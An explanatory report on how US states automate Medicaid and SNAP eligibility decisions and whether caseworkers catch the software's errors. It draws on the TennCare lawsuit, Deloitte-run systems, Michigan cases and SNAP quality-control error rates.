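# Automated eligibility decisions in health coverage and food assistance, and whether caseworkers correct their errors

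## How eligibility is decided and which steps are automated

Automated eligibility determination is the use of software to decide, or help decide, who receives a public benefit. US states use it for Medicaid, the public health coverage programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, and for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main food assistance programme, formerly known as food stamps. Each state's eligibility system is the software that stores case data, applies the programme rules, and issues decisions and notices. Software errors and wrong figures entered by people can both cause wrongful exclusions, in which someone who meets the rules is denied benefits or has them terminated or suspended.

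Despite common assurances, a caseworker who knows the rules may not catch such mistakes. "Caseworker" can mean an eligibility worker, a public employee who processes applications and renewals and has authority to decide them. It can also mean a navigator, who works for a nonprofit and advises applicants but cannot decide their cases. Whether either could catch a mistake depends on which parts of a case a person looks at and what the file contains at that point.

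### The two programmes

SNAP gives low-income households a monthly sum for groceries. It served an average of 41.7 million people a month in fiscal 2024, about one American in eight, according to federal figures cited in *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), a study of SNAP call centres. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme, and state or county agencies decide who qualifies. In November 2026, PBS News reported that 5.5 million people had lost SNAP over the past year and that USDA estimated a proposed rule could end eligibility for about 6.3 million by fiscal 2029 (*Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance*, 2026). Neither figure measures wrongful exclusions, because people whom new rules make ineligible are counted together with people who still qualify.

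USDA pays the full cost of SNAP benefits and shares administrative costs with the states. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 cut the federal share of administrative costs from 50% to 25% starting in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026 (USDA, 2025). The law also requires states to start paying part of the cost of benefits. In *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, Higham (2026) reported that congressional negotiators had agreed to delay this requirement by two years, to fiscal 2030, in a bill that had not yet passed.

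The amount a state will owe depends on its payment error rate, which is SNAP overpayments plus underpayments as a share of benefits issued. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* attributes that rate largely to unintentional mistakes by workers and households, and to eligibility systems that apply policy incorrectly or require staff to use workarounds. The rate excludes families who were wrongly denied benefits, because they received no payment. A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers denials.

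Medicaid pays for medical care. The federal government and the states fund it jointly, and the states run it under federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* explains that SNAP works out eligibility and benefits by household. Medicaid decides eligibility person by person, so a child can qualify when the parent does not, and this difference matters a good deal for the software.

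### A case from application to renewal

A mother with two children and one job who applies for health coverage and food assistance probably starts online. Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) draws on interviews with 24 officials in seven states. It found online applications in all seven, and cites a count of 35 states with a single application for three or more programmes. A navigator or a contractor may help the mother fill in the form. The portal then passes her answers to one shared eligibility system or to several separate ones.

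A SNAP applicant must then have an interview with an eligibility worker, and software handles the scheduling or the telephone queue. Daw and colleagues point out that federal rules require the interview within 30 days but set no standard for how easy it must be to get one. Instead of scheduling interviews, Missouri sends applicants a letter telling them to ring a call centre. Medicaid does not require an in-person interview for people who qualify on income alone.

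To verify the application, the eligibility system next queries Social Security data, state unemployment and death records, and commercial payroll files such as Equifax's Work Number. The applicant supplies pay stubs, a lease or other documents for whatever those records do not settle. In SNAP, contractors may scan the documents and run the data matches, but an eligibility worker has to judge whether the proof is enough.

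The software then applies the coded rules to the data on file and produces a provisional determination. In the usual design, as Digital Government Hub describes it, a caseworker reviews this result before it becomes final. That review is the strongest support for the assurance that caseworkers correct errors, but it does not happen everywhere. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the National Health Law Program, a legal advocacy group, wrote of automated Medicaid terminations "with no human review". The group was drawing on its own experience, so its account shows that such terminations happen but not how often.

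Correspondence software turns the result into a notice and sends it by post or electronically. If the mother disagrees, she can appeal and ask for a hearing. Some systems let her file the appeal online, but a person hears it. Since the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, courts have treated welfare benefits as property that a state may not take away without notice and a chance to be heard.

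Approval lasts for a limited period. SNAP households generally have to requalify every six to twelve months, usually with another interview. Medicaid agencies must first attempt an automatic renewal, which officials call ex parte renewal. The system checks data the state already holds and, if the data are sufficient, extends coverage without asking the enrollee for anything. Otherwise, the enrollee receives a form and a deadline. Federal regulations have limited Medicaid renewals to one a year for people who qualify based on income. The 2025 law moves adults in the Medicaid expansion to a six-month cycle, starting with renewals due at the end of December 2026, so they will face the risks of renewal twice as often.

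States differ in how much of this process they automate. In Pennsylvania, advocates discovered that caseworkers had to manually process renewals for anyone who received both Medicaid and SNAP, according to the National Health Law Program. Other states excluded people who qualify through age or disability from automatic renewal, although many of them live on Social Security income that hardly changes.

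### Four kinds of tool

"Automation" here covers four different things. The oldest is the rules engine, a program that holds the eligibility policy as code and applies it to the facts of a case. It always returns the same answer for the same facts. Some states use commercial products, some use systems built by the consultancy Deloitte, and some still use mainframes programmed in COBOL, a language from around 1960. Someone has to translate the policy into code, and outsiders can rarely check the translation. Digital Government Hub found no state or federal agency that publishes its eligibility rules as open code.

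Data matching compares what the agency knows about a person with wage files, property records and other databases. Its errors come from stale records and loose matching criteria. The National Health Law Program describes asset checks that linked people to real estate by first and last name alone, after which those people had to prove they did not own it. Some states also re-checked Social Security numbers at every renewal, which produced mismatches for people who had changed their names. Matches between renewals can go wrong even when the record is accurate. Extra holiday shifts or a change of employer may trigger a request for an explanation, and a person who doesn't respond can lose coverage even though their income is still under the limit.

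A third group of tools, robotic process automation, consists of bots that type into the eligibility system what a worker would otherwise have typed. *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wroblewska, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) covers three of them. Bots in Connecticut and Georgia entered data from online SNAP renewals, and one in New Mexico updated addresses and authorised representatives. Each wrote a case note on what it had done and created tasks for workers to finish. Such a bot makes no typing errors and skips no screens, but it enters a client's mistake exactly as the client made it. The bots did not visibly speed up decisions. Connecticut cases that went through the bot took more days, and Georgia's showed no statistically significant change. However, the researchers had no data on worker productivity, and staff distrust and pandemic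 shortages complicated the comparison.

Language models, the newest of the four, read documents or answer questions in ordinary prose. Unlike a rules engine, a model can give different answers to the same question. Federal policy is stricter for language models than for bots. *AI Powered SNAP Modernization* (2024), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, summarises January 2024 USDA guidance that requires any use of AI in SNAP to be approved as a waiver or a demonstration project. For some bots, a state only has to file a "major change" notification at least 120 days ahead.

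Most documented wrongful exclusions trace back to rules engines and data matching. This is partly because both have been in use far longer than other automated tools, and partly because both feed directly into the eligibility determination, unlike a bot that updates an address.

### One wrong entry

Suppose the mother earns $1,000 before tax every two weeks and has no other income, and nobody in the household is elderly or disabled. SNAP counts monthly income, and the standard federal conversion multiplies pay by 2.15 if it comes every two weeks and by 4.3 if it comes weekly. Someone wrongly selects "weekly" on the income screen. The income limits below come from USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memo to state agencies with the figures for October 2026 to September 2027 in the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C.

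| | Entered correctly, as two-weekly | Entered wrongly, as weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on the stub | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Multiplier | 2.15 | 4.3 |
| Gross monthly income | $2,150 | $4,300 |
| Gross limit, household of three | $2,960 | $2,960 |
| Net income, after the 20% earnings deduction and the $217 standard deduction | $1,503 | $3,223 |
| Net limit, household of three | $2,277 | $2,277 |
| Result | Eligible | Denied |

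The benefit equals the maximum for three people, $808, minus 30% of net income. With the correct entry, the family would receive about $357 a month, or more if its rent were high enough for a further deduction. Many states apply a higher gross income limit, up to twice the poverty level, or roughly $4,550 for this household. The wrong entry would fall below that limit, but the family would still get nothing, because 30% of the resulting $3,223 net income is $967, more than the maximum benefit.

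The rules engine made no error here, since "$1,000" and "weekly" are both valid entries and the arithmetic that follows is correct. The pay stub would have exposed the mistake. It shows the first and last day of the fourteen-day pay period and usually a year-to-date total too low for a weekly salary of $1,000. Quarterly wage records might also have revealed the discrepancy, because an employer would report about $6,500 for the quarter, while the income in the eligibility system implies $12,900.

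Someone has to open the pay stub and compare it with the income screen, and in SNAP that has to be an eligibility worker, either the one who took the interview or the one who reviewed the result. A contractor who scanned the stub could have left a comment on the case but could not have changed the income field. If the mother calls afterwards, a call-centre contractor may tell her that the denial was for excess income. A navigator could work out what happened by comparing the stub with the denial notice, if the notice gives the income figure the state used.

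### What a caseworker can see

The pay entry is a data error, the kind a caseworker is best placed to catch because the file often contains evidence against it. But when a property database wrongly lists an applicant as owning a house, the file may contain nothing that contradicts the record, and the caseworker sees only an asset over the limit.

An error in the coded rules is harder to spot. In 2023, when states resumed Medicaid renewals after the pandemic, systems in 29 states were found to be checking eligibility for automatic renewal by household, although the law required a check for each person. According to Digital Government Hub, hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost coverage, along with adults. Every fact in such a child's file could be accurate. To notice the error, a worker would have had to open the case, work out the child's eligibility separately from the parent's,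 and trust that answer over the system's. Even then, the worker would have seen only one odd result, because the pattern shows up only across many cases or in the code.

Even when a decision is right, the notice may give the wrong reason, leave out the deadline or go to an old address. The system keeps a copy of the letter, but a worker who reviews the determination has no particular reason to read it. That leaves the recipient to notice the mistake, if the letter arrives. The National Health Law Program reports that many states ended Medicaid coverage when the post office returned a letter as undeliverable, even when the letter had not asked the person to do anything.

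A procedural denial is a denial or termination for missing a step, such as an interview or a form, rather than for failing the eligibility rules. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three SNAP applicants is denied this way. In Missouri, Daw and colleagues report, procedural denials made up nearly half of all denials. Some of these applicants would not have qualified anyway, so a procedural denial is not always a wrongful exclusion. The file can look complete to a reviewer because it records that no interview took place, but not, for example, that the applicant called twenty times and never got through. Without an interview, the file may also lack the facts needed to tell whether the applicant was eligible. Knowing the income rules is of little use to the reviewer in such a case, but the call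 centre's records or a call to the applicant would help.

### Who may make the decision

The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use staff hired under a merit system, which in practice means civil servants, to certify households for SNAP. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program—Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) lists what only these employees may do: interview applicants, determine eligibility, handle appeals and complaints about specific cases, and act on any change that could affect eligibility or benefits. Contractors may do much of the surrounding work, though some of it requires USDA's prior approval. USDA bases these limits on earlier attempts to use private contractors in certification, which it says led to "multiple handoffs" and staff who did not know the programme well enough, cost the government money and harmed applicants. The rule requires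 a public employee to make the decision but does not specify how closely that employee must check the software's proposed result.

Medicaid's rules on who may decide eligibility are looser than SNAP's. The Social Security Act requires states to run the programme under merit-based personnel standards, and a federal regulation, 42 CFR 431.10, lets a state Medicaid agency delegate eligibility decisions only to a government agency that has such standards. That regulation has no equivalent to SNAP's list of reserved tasks. A USDA statement reproduced in Augusta Free Press' *USDA expands flexibility, encourages program integration in SNAP administration* calls SNAP "unique among federal programs" in requiring civil servants to certify applicants.

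A change in federal guidance in March 2025 called both requirements into question. Guidance from 2024 had limited states to their own and local government personnel in federally funded programmes that require a merit system. The Office of Personnel Management's *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) withdrew that limit and let states choose how to staff these programmes unless another statute or regulation prescribes a method. It does not name SNAP or Medicaid. SNAP has its own statute, and in May 2026 USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) told states that the department was still reviewing how that statute fits with the new guidance. Meanwhile, it invited states to propose demonstration projects in which staff outside the merit system would certify households. An earlier USDA memo on interviews by such staff required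 projects of this type to evaluate the effects on payment accuracy, access and customer service.

The House farm bill would have let states hire private companies to certify SNAP households and exempted the switch from the "major change" rules, according to an April description by FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group that opposed it. The compromise text released in December, the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026), instead lists a "staffing flexibility demonstration project," a heading that suggests a trial rather than a general permission. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, and the merit-staff requirement for SNAP remained in force.

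## How lawsuits and investigations explain wrongful exclusion

In 2020, enrollees in TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, sued its director, Stephen Smith, over coverage that they said the state had wrongly ended. The Tennessee Justice Center, one of the groups that represented them, lists thirty-five plaintiffs, children and adults, in its summary, *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. After a five-day trial in November 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled largely in their favour in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) traces individual cases through the software, the post, the call centre and the appeals office. Both sides had agreed before trial on many of the dates and causes it reports.

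TennCare covers about 1.7 million people. Until 2019 it used two older systems, neither of which could decide eligibility by itself. In May 2019 the state replaced them with the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS), which Deloitte designed and built, and launched it statewide. TEDS often approves an application or renewal overnight without human involvement, and it can end coverage the same way.

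### Disability categories that TEDS missed

The most serious software faults affected people whose coverage depended on Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for low-income people who are elderly, blind or disabled. Anyone who receives SSI qualifies for TennCare automatically. Some former recipients also qualify, but the system can identify them only if it has a record of their SSI history.

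| Category | Who qualifies | What the system has to know |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | People who receive SSI now | Current SSI payments |
| Disabled Adult Child | People disabled before age 22 who lost SSI because they began to receive Social Security on a parent's record, or because those benefits rose | Past SSI and the reason it stopped |
| Pickle, after the congressman behind the rule | People who once received SSI and Social Security in the same month and would qualify for SSI today if later cost-of-living increases did not count | Past SSI and the later increases |
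| Widow/Widower | Disabled widowed people aged 50 to 65 who would still qualify for SSI if their widow's or widower's benefit did not count | Past SSI and the type of benefit that replaced it |

For several months after the launch, TEDS did not consistently load the data that should have prompted a check for Pickle eligibility. TennCare also failed to properly load the indicators that a person may belong in the Disabled Adult Child or Widow/Widower categories. Even a correctly coded rule for a category can miss an eligible person if the indicator is never loaded.

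Workers who knew the rules could still find the missing indicators by searching the interface data, the records from outside agencies. The court found that workers "did not consistently do" this, and they often missed the error. The opinion is inconsistent about how long the problem lasted. According to one finding, workers had to search the interface data until 2020, but according to others, TennCare did not load the indicators properly until April 2023.

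Such a search failed for Patrick Guyton, who qualified for coverage as a Disabled Adult Child. In May 2023 a TennCare employee looked for the indicator in its "normal place", did not find it and concluded that he belonged in another category. Kimberly Hagan, who ran TennCare's eligibility process, testified that the employee should have looked elsewhere too. Guyton's mother then returned a questionnaire stating that he had once received SSI and now received Social Security. A worker could have inferred the right category from those answers. She also wrote in the margin that he was enrolled in a state disability programme, which was another ground for coverage, and faxed proof. TennCare still sent a termination notice in June. She appealed in time to keep his coverage, and in July TennCare agreed it had made a mistake.

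TennCare's *Defendant's Post-Trial Brief* (2024) attributes this case to worker error. The worker did make a mistake, but it happened because the software did not show the marker where staff expected it.

Other people ended up in the wrong category when TennCare moved their records into TEDS. The choice between the Pickle and Disabled Adult Child categories can determine whether someone qualifies. Suppose a man receives $1,200 a month in Social Security on his father's record, of which $100 comes from cost-of-living increases since he lost SSI. The Disabled Adult Child rule counts none of that money, so he qualifies. The Pickle rule excludes only the $100, which leaves him with $1,100 in countable income, above the $914 limit that TennCare applied to Guyton in 2023.

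Michael Hill and Kerry Vaughn both belonged in the Disabled Adult Child category, but the January 2019 transfer put them in the Pickle category. TEDS classed Hill as over the limit and began ending his coverage. A worker who knew the rules for both categories and checked why his SSI had stopped could have caught the error. His lawyers sent TennCare the supporting information in June 2019, and on July 3 a call-centre representative searched TEDS and found documents on file. TennCare still ended his coverage in September, backdated to July. After his lawyers called, it reinstated him in October while his appeal continued, but it did not put him in the right category until April 2020, more than nine months after his lawyers had sent the information.

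Carlissa Caudill and Johnny Walker were still receiving SSI, which should have established their eligibility, but TEDS did not identify them as recipients. TennCare blamed faulty data from the Social Security Administration in Caudill's case. Her record suggested that her SSI had stopped, so knowing the rules would have been of limited use to a worker unless they also questioned the record and checked it with Social Security.

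Caudill had little chance to prompt that check. The questionnaire TennCare sent her did not ask about SSI, so she wrote in the margin that she had stage 4 COPD, a severe lung disease. TennCare later asked her what mistake the agency had made and closed her first appeal when it did not get the facts it wanted. It also rejected two new applications. She spent two months without coverage and put off care her doctor had ordered.

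Walker's sister told the call centre in August 2019 that he had TennCare because of his disability. TennCare closed his appeal as late and denied his new application. On October 10, lawyers wrote to the agency's general counsel that Walker received SSI, and TennCare restored his coverage the next day. It restored Caudill's coverage 20 days after a similar letter. TennCare staff made both corrections, but only after a lawyer had told them which fact to check.

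### Merged households and misdirected mail

TEDS groups enrollees by household. During the transfer, TennCare put some people in the wrong household and dropped others from the right one, and these errors could also give people the wrong address. DiJuana Davis's family shared a case number with another family in one of the old systems, so the transfer merged the two families. TEDS sent the Davis family's letters to the wrong address, received no reply and ended coverage for Davis and her five children in August 2019.

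Davis lost the chance to have an operation that TennCare had already approved. By the time she tried to reschedule, she was pregnant and could not have it. The court found that she suffered significant complications that the operation would have prevented.

The termination record would have made the case look like an ordinary failure to respond. An eligibility worker who opened the household's file might have noticed a second family in it, but TennCare had no way of knowing which households it had sorted wrongly. It relied on enrollees to appeal or reapply. Staff found the error in Davis's case in October, when they reviewed her claim that the notices had gone to the wrong address.

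Elijah Love's case involved a different address error. A form reporting his birth gave separate home and mailing addresses, but TEDS loaded only the home address. It sent his approval there, and the approval gave a coverage start date later than his birth. By the time his mother appealed in January 2020, the deadline had passed and she had an unpaid bill of $2,647.95 at the paediatrician's office. A worker could have spotted the wrong start date by comparing it with his date of birth. TennCare corrected the date in March, after lawyers asked it to reopen the appeal.

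### Contradictions already in the file

A worker could sometimes have caught an error without searching outside data or doubting an official record. In 2019, TennCare approved both parents and a newborn in the Turner family but denied the two older children. A defect had stopped TEDS from automatically giving the children Transitional Medicaid, a temporary extension of coverage, when their parents received it.

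An eligibility worker who knew that rule could have seen the problem by comparing the family members' results. Samantha Turner, the children's mother, noticed it and told the call centre in June that if she, her husband and one child qualified, the other two should as well. Six weeks later, TennCare wrote to ask the family what mistake they thought the agency had made. The parents said the letters reached them after the deadline, and by then TennCare had closed the appeals. Their daughter Annaleigh had no coverage from September until January 2020. Their son Jackson, who had lost his coverage before TennCare began using TEDS, did not get it back until February.

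Jennifer King called on August 26, 2019, six days after the deadline, and completed her family's renewal by phone. TennCare recorded the renewal as "completed and ran for eligibility". Two days later, TEDS issued a notice ending coverage for her husband and two children on the grounds that they had not responded. Anyone who read the call notes could have questioned this procedural denial. The three went without coverage for three months, until the appeals team processed the August renewal and approved them.

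Workers also made mistakes unrelated to the software. In August 2023 a TennCare worker wrongly ended coverage for Curtis Amos, who is paralysed and needs eleven hours of nursing a day, without sending him a notice. His lawyers found out by checking his online account, and he had his coverage back two weeks later. Keith Cottle called to report that TennCare had the wrong address for his daughter, who has leukaemia. The call-centre representative then entered the wrong address on her new application.

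### Why enrollees struggled to get an error corrected

Most appeals began with a phone call to TennCare's call centre, which is run by a contractor. Its roughly 400 workers are not eligibility specialists and cannot decide cases. TennCare trained them to suggest a new application when callers had missed the appeal deadline, even though it accepted late appeals for good cause. When Davis called three days after losing coverage, a representative told her that her only option was to apply again, which was "not true" according to the opinion.

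The notices gave people little help in finding mistakes. In all of them, TennCare told people it had looked at them "for different kinds of coverage", which the court found misleading because TEDS could not reliably check some of the categories. Guyton's notice gave an income limit for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid you get" but did not name the kind, so even a navigator who knew the programme well would have had to guess which category TennCare had used. Until December 2022, TennCare also cited a 95-page set of rules in its termination notices without specifying which rule applied, and more than 179,000 people received a notice with that citation.

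TennCare also screened appeals before allowing a hearing. If staff had not already settled an appeal, an agency lawyer checked the file for a "valid factual dispute", meaning a disagreement that would change the outcome if the enrollee were right. Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, say this made people prove at the outset that they would win. They work for the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case, and their description goes further than the written policy, which did not require proof at that stage. But the policy could still require an enrollee like Caudill to identify a mistake in data she could not see. The court ruled that the policy violated the Medicaid Act and the constitutional right to due process.

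### How long the state knew, and its defence

Crenshaw found that TennCare knew about the faults in TEDS and was "lethargic" in fixing them. TennCare did not start asking Social Security to confirm that a person's SSI had stopped, before using that information to deny coverage, until more than a year after the launch. It did not properly load the Disabled Adult Child and Widow/Widower indicators until April 2023, according to the later of two dates in the opinion. It added questions about past SSI to its questionnaires in September 2023, more than four years after the launch and two months before the trial. A pandemic freeze on most Medicaid terminations, from March 2020 to April 2023, must have limited the harm for much of that time.

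Hagan acknowledged that federal law required the notices to include a specific legal citation. She said TennCare could not provide one at first because it was rewriting its rules, and that it later gave priority to other system changes. The rules became final in August 2019, but the notices kept using a general citation for more than three years.

TennCare argued that errors are inevitable in a programme of its size and that it had promptly fixed every systemic flaw it identified. It pointed out that fewer than half of the named class representatives testified and that their problems had different causes. It also argued that TEDS had considered the disability categories even when the result was wrong, because it was programmed to test every category in order and the errors came from bad data, workers' mistakes or other defects.

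The parties disagreed partly about what it means to consider someone for a category. TennCare argued that it had done so because the rule existed and the software ran it. Crenshaw asked whether the agency had used the information it held, and concluded that TEDS had "functionally ignored" some categories. He also held the agency responsible for errors by its software and staff, which he called "ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes". Because the faults shut disabled people out of coverage they were entitled to, he found that TennCare had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act.

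TennCare won on other points. The judge rejected a claim that notices had to explain why a person failed to qualify in each of more than 40 categories. He also found that the plaintiffs had not proved in-person help was inadequate, because they identified nobody who had asked for it and been refused.

### What happened after the ruling

The plaintiffs sought an injunction, not damages. They wanted TennCare to stop terminating coverage until it had checked every possible eligibility category, and to reinstate class members until it had properly reassessed them. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (Crenshaw, 2022) had allowed the class action to proceed in part but denied an earlier request for a preliminary injunction.

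The 2024 ruling left the remedy to be decided later and sent the two sides to mediation. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024) favoured backdated reinstatement and a commitment to fix the underlying problems. In a September order, Crenshaw (2024) said that the ruling was not yet final and that the time to appeal would start only when mediation succeeded or any later proceedings ended. No settlement, remedy or appeal was known by early December 2026.

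### Deloitte's role in state systems

Tennessee is one of many states that rely on Deloitte. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) reports that 25 states had awarded the company contracts for eligibility systems, worth at least $5 billion in total. Those states had 53 million Medicaid enrollees in April 2023. Using state audits, court documents and interviews, the reporters found that some systems had issued incorrect notices, sent paperwork to the wrong addresses and frozen for hours at a time, and that repairs could take months.

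The figure of 53 million counts the people who depend on these systems, not those who have experienced an error. Deloitte has so many contracts that it is likely to account for many of the known failures, so a list of faults does not show that its systems perform worse than its competitors'.

State officials and contractors share responsibility for the faults. In Tennessee, Deloitte built TEDS and still maintains it, but Hagan had the final say on the design and decides on updates. A worker who notices a mistake in the coded rules may be able to fix one person's case, but preventing the same error in other cases takes a decision by state officials and, usually, work by the contractor.

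### Michigan's unregistered disability

A similar problem appeared in Michigan, where Deloitte has operated Bridges, the eligibility system for Medicaid and SNAP, since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million. The KFF Health News investigation *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (2026) found that Bridges had wrongly denied some disabled people coverage and directed others to more limited benefits.

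Marie Noon, who has a rare form of inflammatory arthritis, applied for Medicaid in 2025 after losing her private insurance. She had gone back to work after years of illness and qualified through a programme for disabled adults with jobs. But Bridges did not register her disability, so it overlooked that programme and found that she earned too much.

As with Hill in Tennessee, the stated reason was income, but the error was in the eligibility category. A reviewer who checked only whether Noon's earnings exceeded the limit would have found nothing wrong. To find the error, the reviewer had to check whether that was the right limit for her. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for her prescriptions, and her doctor agreed to see her less often to keep the bills down.

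KFF Health News based its account of the denial on documents and on interviews with Noon and Anastassia Kolosova, the disability rights attorney who helped her overturn it. Kolosova attributed the denial to an IT error. A disability can go unregistered because an answer on a form does not transfer, a data match fails or a worker leaves a field blank. If Noon's application or supporting papers mentioned her disability, an eligibility worker who knew about the programme for working disabled people could have noticed that the denial conflicted with them. The reversal confirms that the decision was wrong, but does not show whether a worker had reviewed it beforehand.

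Deloitte told KFF Health News that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" of Medicaid for disabled people, and that states own the systems and set their specifications. Michigan's health department said it was "not aware of any widespread or systemic issues" with the disability categories in Bridges. Neither statement rules out errors in individual cases like Noon's. The investigation alleges a broader problem than Deloitte or the department accepts, but its evidence did not undergo cross-examination like that in Tennessee.

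### Michigan's felony-warrant match

In *Barry v. Lyon*, an earlier Michigan case about food assistance, the state automatically checked recipients against police records of outstanding felony warrants and disqualified those who matched. Federal law is narrower. It bars people who are "fleeing" to avoid prosecution or custody for a felony, and it directs the federal government to make sure that states disqualify people whom the police are actively seeking. A warrant alone proves neither flight nor an active search, because the person may not know about it and the police may not be looking for them.

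In 2016 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and Tennessee, ruled that Michigan could not disqualify people based on a warrant alone. It also ruled that a notice ending benefits must state the intended action, the reason for it, the specific legal provision and the right to appeal. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee used those requirements to reject TennCare's citation of 95 pages of rules.

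The fault in *Barry* differed from those in TEDS because the software did what the state intended. Even when it matched the right person to a valid warrant, it could wrongly exclude them. A worker who checked the result against Michigan's policy would have found it correct. A worker who knew the federal test could have seen that a warrant did not prove the person was fleeing, but would have had to go against state policy to correct the exclusion. The ruling depended on whether the policy was lawful, not on whether any worker had noticed the conflict.

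### Limits of this evidence

Court records and investigations can show in detail how an exclusion happened and establish a minimum number of cases. The Tennessee opinion identifies at least fourteen people who went without coverage for weeks or months before TennCare restored it: six in the Davis family, three in the King family, two Turner children, Caudill, Walker and Skai Anders. TEDS also wrongly denied Transitional Medicaid to Anders, a girl with spina bifida. The true number of people who lost coverage must be higher, since the same faults affected other enrollees.

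Larger figures can overstate the number of people wrongly excluded. The certified class in the TennCare lawsuit includes everyone who has lost coverage since March 19, 2019, except those who asked to leave, so it includes some people who no longer qualified. Selendy Gay (2024), a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, described a class of more than 100,000 people who had been "improperly disenrolled". The 179,000 people who received the general legal citation got a defective notice, but not necessarily a wrong decision.

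These cases cannot show how often eligibility systems make mistakes, because lawyers and reporters look for people who have been harmed. Judge Crenshaw raised this problem when he excluded testimony from the plaintiffs' expert on disability access, who had not drawn a random sample of case files and seemed to have relied on sources the plaintiffs selected. He also wrote that TEDS works as intended for hundreds of thousands of people.

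Lawsuits and investigations also rarely capture the errors that caseworkers correct, because someone whose eligibility worker fixes a mistake before a notice goes out has no reason to sue or call a reporter. People who lose coverage and give up are likely to be missing too. The Tennessee cases show that workers sometimes overlooked errors they could have seen, but estimating how often they did so would require a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged.

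## What official statistics show about wrongful denials

Under a federal programme called quality control, states re-examine a random sample of their SNAP cases every month, including denials that nobody appealed or took to a lawyer. The results come closer than any court record to measuring how often states get denials wrong, although both advocates and state officials have misread them.

### How SNAP quality control works

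Each state draws two samples, one from households that received SNAP in the month under review and the other from denials, terminations and suspensions. State reviewers who took no part in the original decisions investigate the cases, and federal reviewers repeat some of the work to check the states' findings.

The reviewer interviews a household that received benefits, checks its circumstances against documents and outside sources, and recalculates the benefit. For a denial, the reviewer works mainly from the case file and may contact the household if the file doesn't answer a question.

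Reviewers use the first sample to calculate the payment error rate (PER), which is based on the dollar value of wrong payments. A denied household received no payment to compare with the correct one, so reviewers use the second sample to calculate the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), the share of denials, terminations and suspensions with a wrong decision, a defective notice or a faulty procedure.

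USDA (2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, equal to $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments. The rate for the year before was 10.93%, which USDA (2025) described as "not a measure of program fraud". The rate is a share of dollars, not households, so it does not support the claim by APHSA's president, quoted in APHSA (2026), that people get the right benefits 90% of the time. If ten households should each receive $200, but one gets $100 too much and another $100 too little, the error rate is 10%, although a fifth of the households got the wrong amount.

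The national CAPER for fiscal 2024 was 43.81%, according to USDA's table of state results, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). South Dakota had the lowest rate, 7.07%, followed by Wisconsin with 18.14%, and Georgia had the highest, 82.30%. The national rate rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 38% in 2018 and has been close to 44% since 2022. There are no figures for the two pandemic years in between.

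FRAC (2026) expected the fiscal 2025 CAPER to be released at the end of June 2026, but no national figure for that year was known by early December. States also compile their own results. For example, the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* covers the state's quality control findings for all of fiscal 2025 and lists CAPER as one of the three areas on which USDA evaluates the state.

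### What counts as an error in a denial

USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the fiscal 2023 CAPER of 44.5% by type of fault. The figures below show how many of 1,000 denials, terminations and suspensions would have each fault at those rates. They add up to more than 445 because a case can have several faults but counts only once in CAPER.

| Finding | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
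| At least one error of any kind | 445 |
| Decision inaccurate | 170 |
| Decision classed as "insufficient" | 20 |
| Notice inaccurate, unclear or missing required language | 220 |
| Action taken too early or too late | 160 |
| Notice late or never sent | 110 |

Reviewers also found procedural mistakes in requests for verification (17%), requests for contact (16%) and notices of missed interviews (17%). Each percentage may cover only the cases that involved that step, so these figures cannot be converted to counts per 1,000.

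The state had made an inaccurate decision in 170 of the 445 flawed cases. In the other 275, or about 62%, reviewers found other faults, usually in the notice, procedure or timing. These faults can do harm, because a person whose notice gives the wrong reason may not know what to appeal, as happened in Tennessee. But a defective notice can also go to someone who is ineligible because their income is well over the limit.

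Some of the 170 inaccurate decisions may have involved households that were ineligible anyway. If a state denies an application for lack of a pay stub that is actually in the file, the denial is inaccurate, but the pay stub may still show that the applicant earns too much to qualify.

FRAC overlooked these distinctions when it wrote that more than half of eligible applicants and participants had been wrongfully denied or cut off in the 14 "states" (including Washington, D.C., and Guam) with a CAPER above 50%. It counted every faulty notice as a wrongful exclusion and everyone in the sample as eligible, and it left out all the eligible people whom the state approved.

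Suppose the agency behind those 1,000 denials also correctly approved 2,000 eligible households, and all 170 households with inaccurate decisions were eligible too. The agency would then have wrongly denied 170 of 2,170 eligible households, or 7.8%. The 2,000 is invented, but the example shows how far the share of eligible people wrongly denied can be from the CAPER. Georgia's 82.30% means that reviewers found a fault in more than four out of five denials, not that the state turned away four out of five eligible people.

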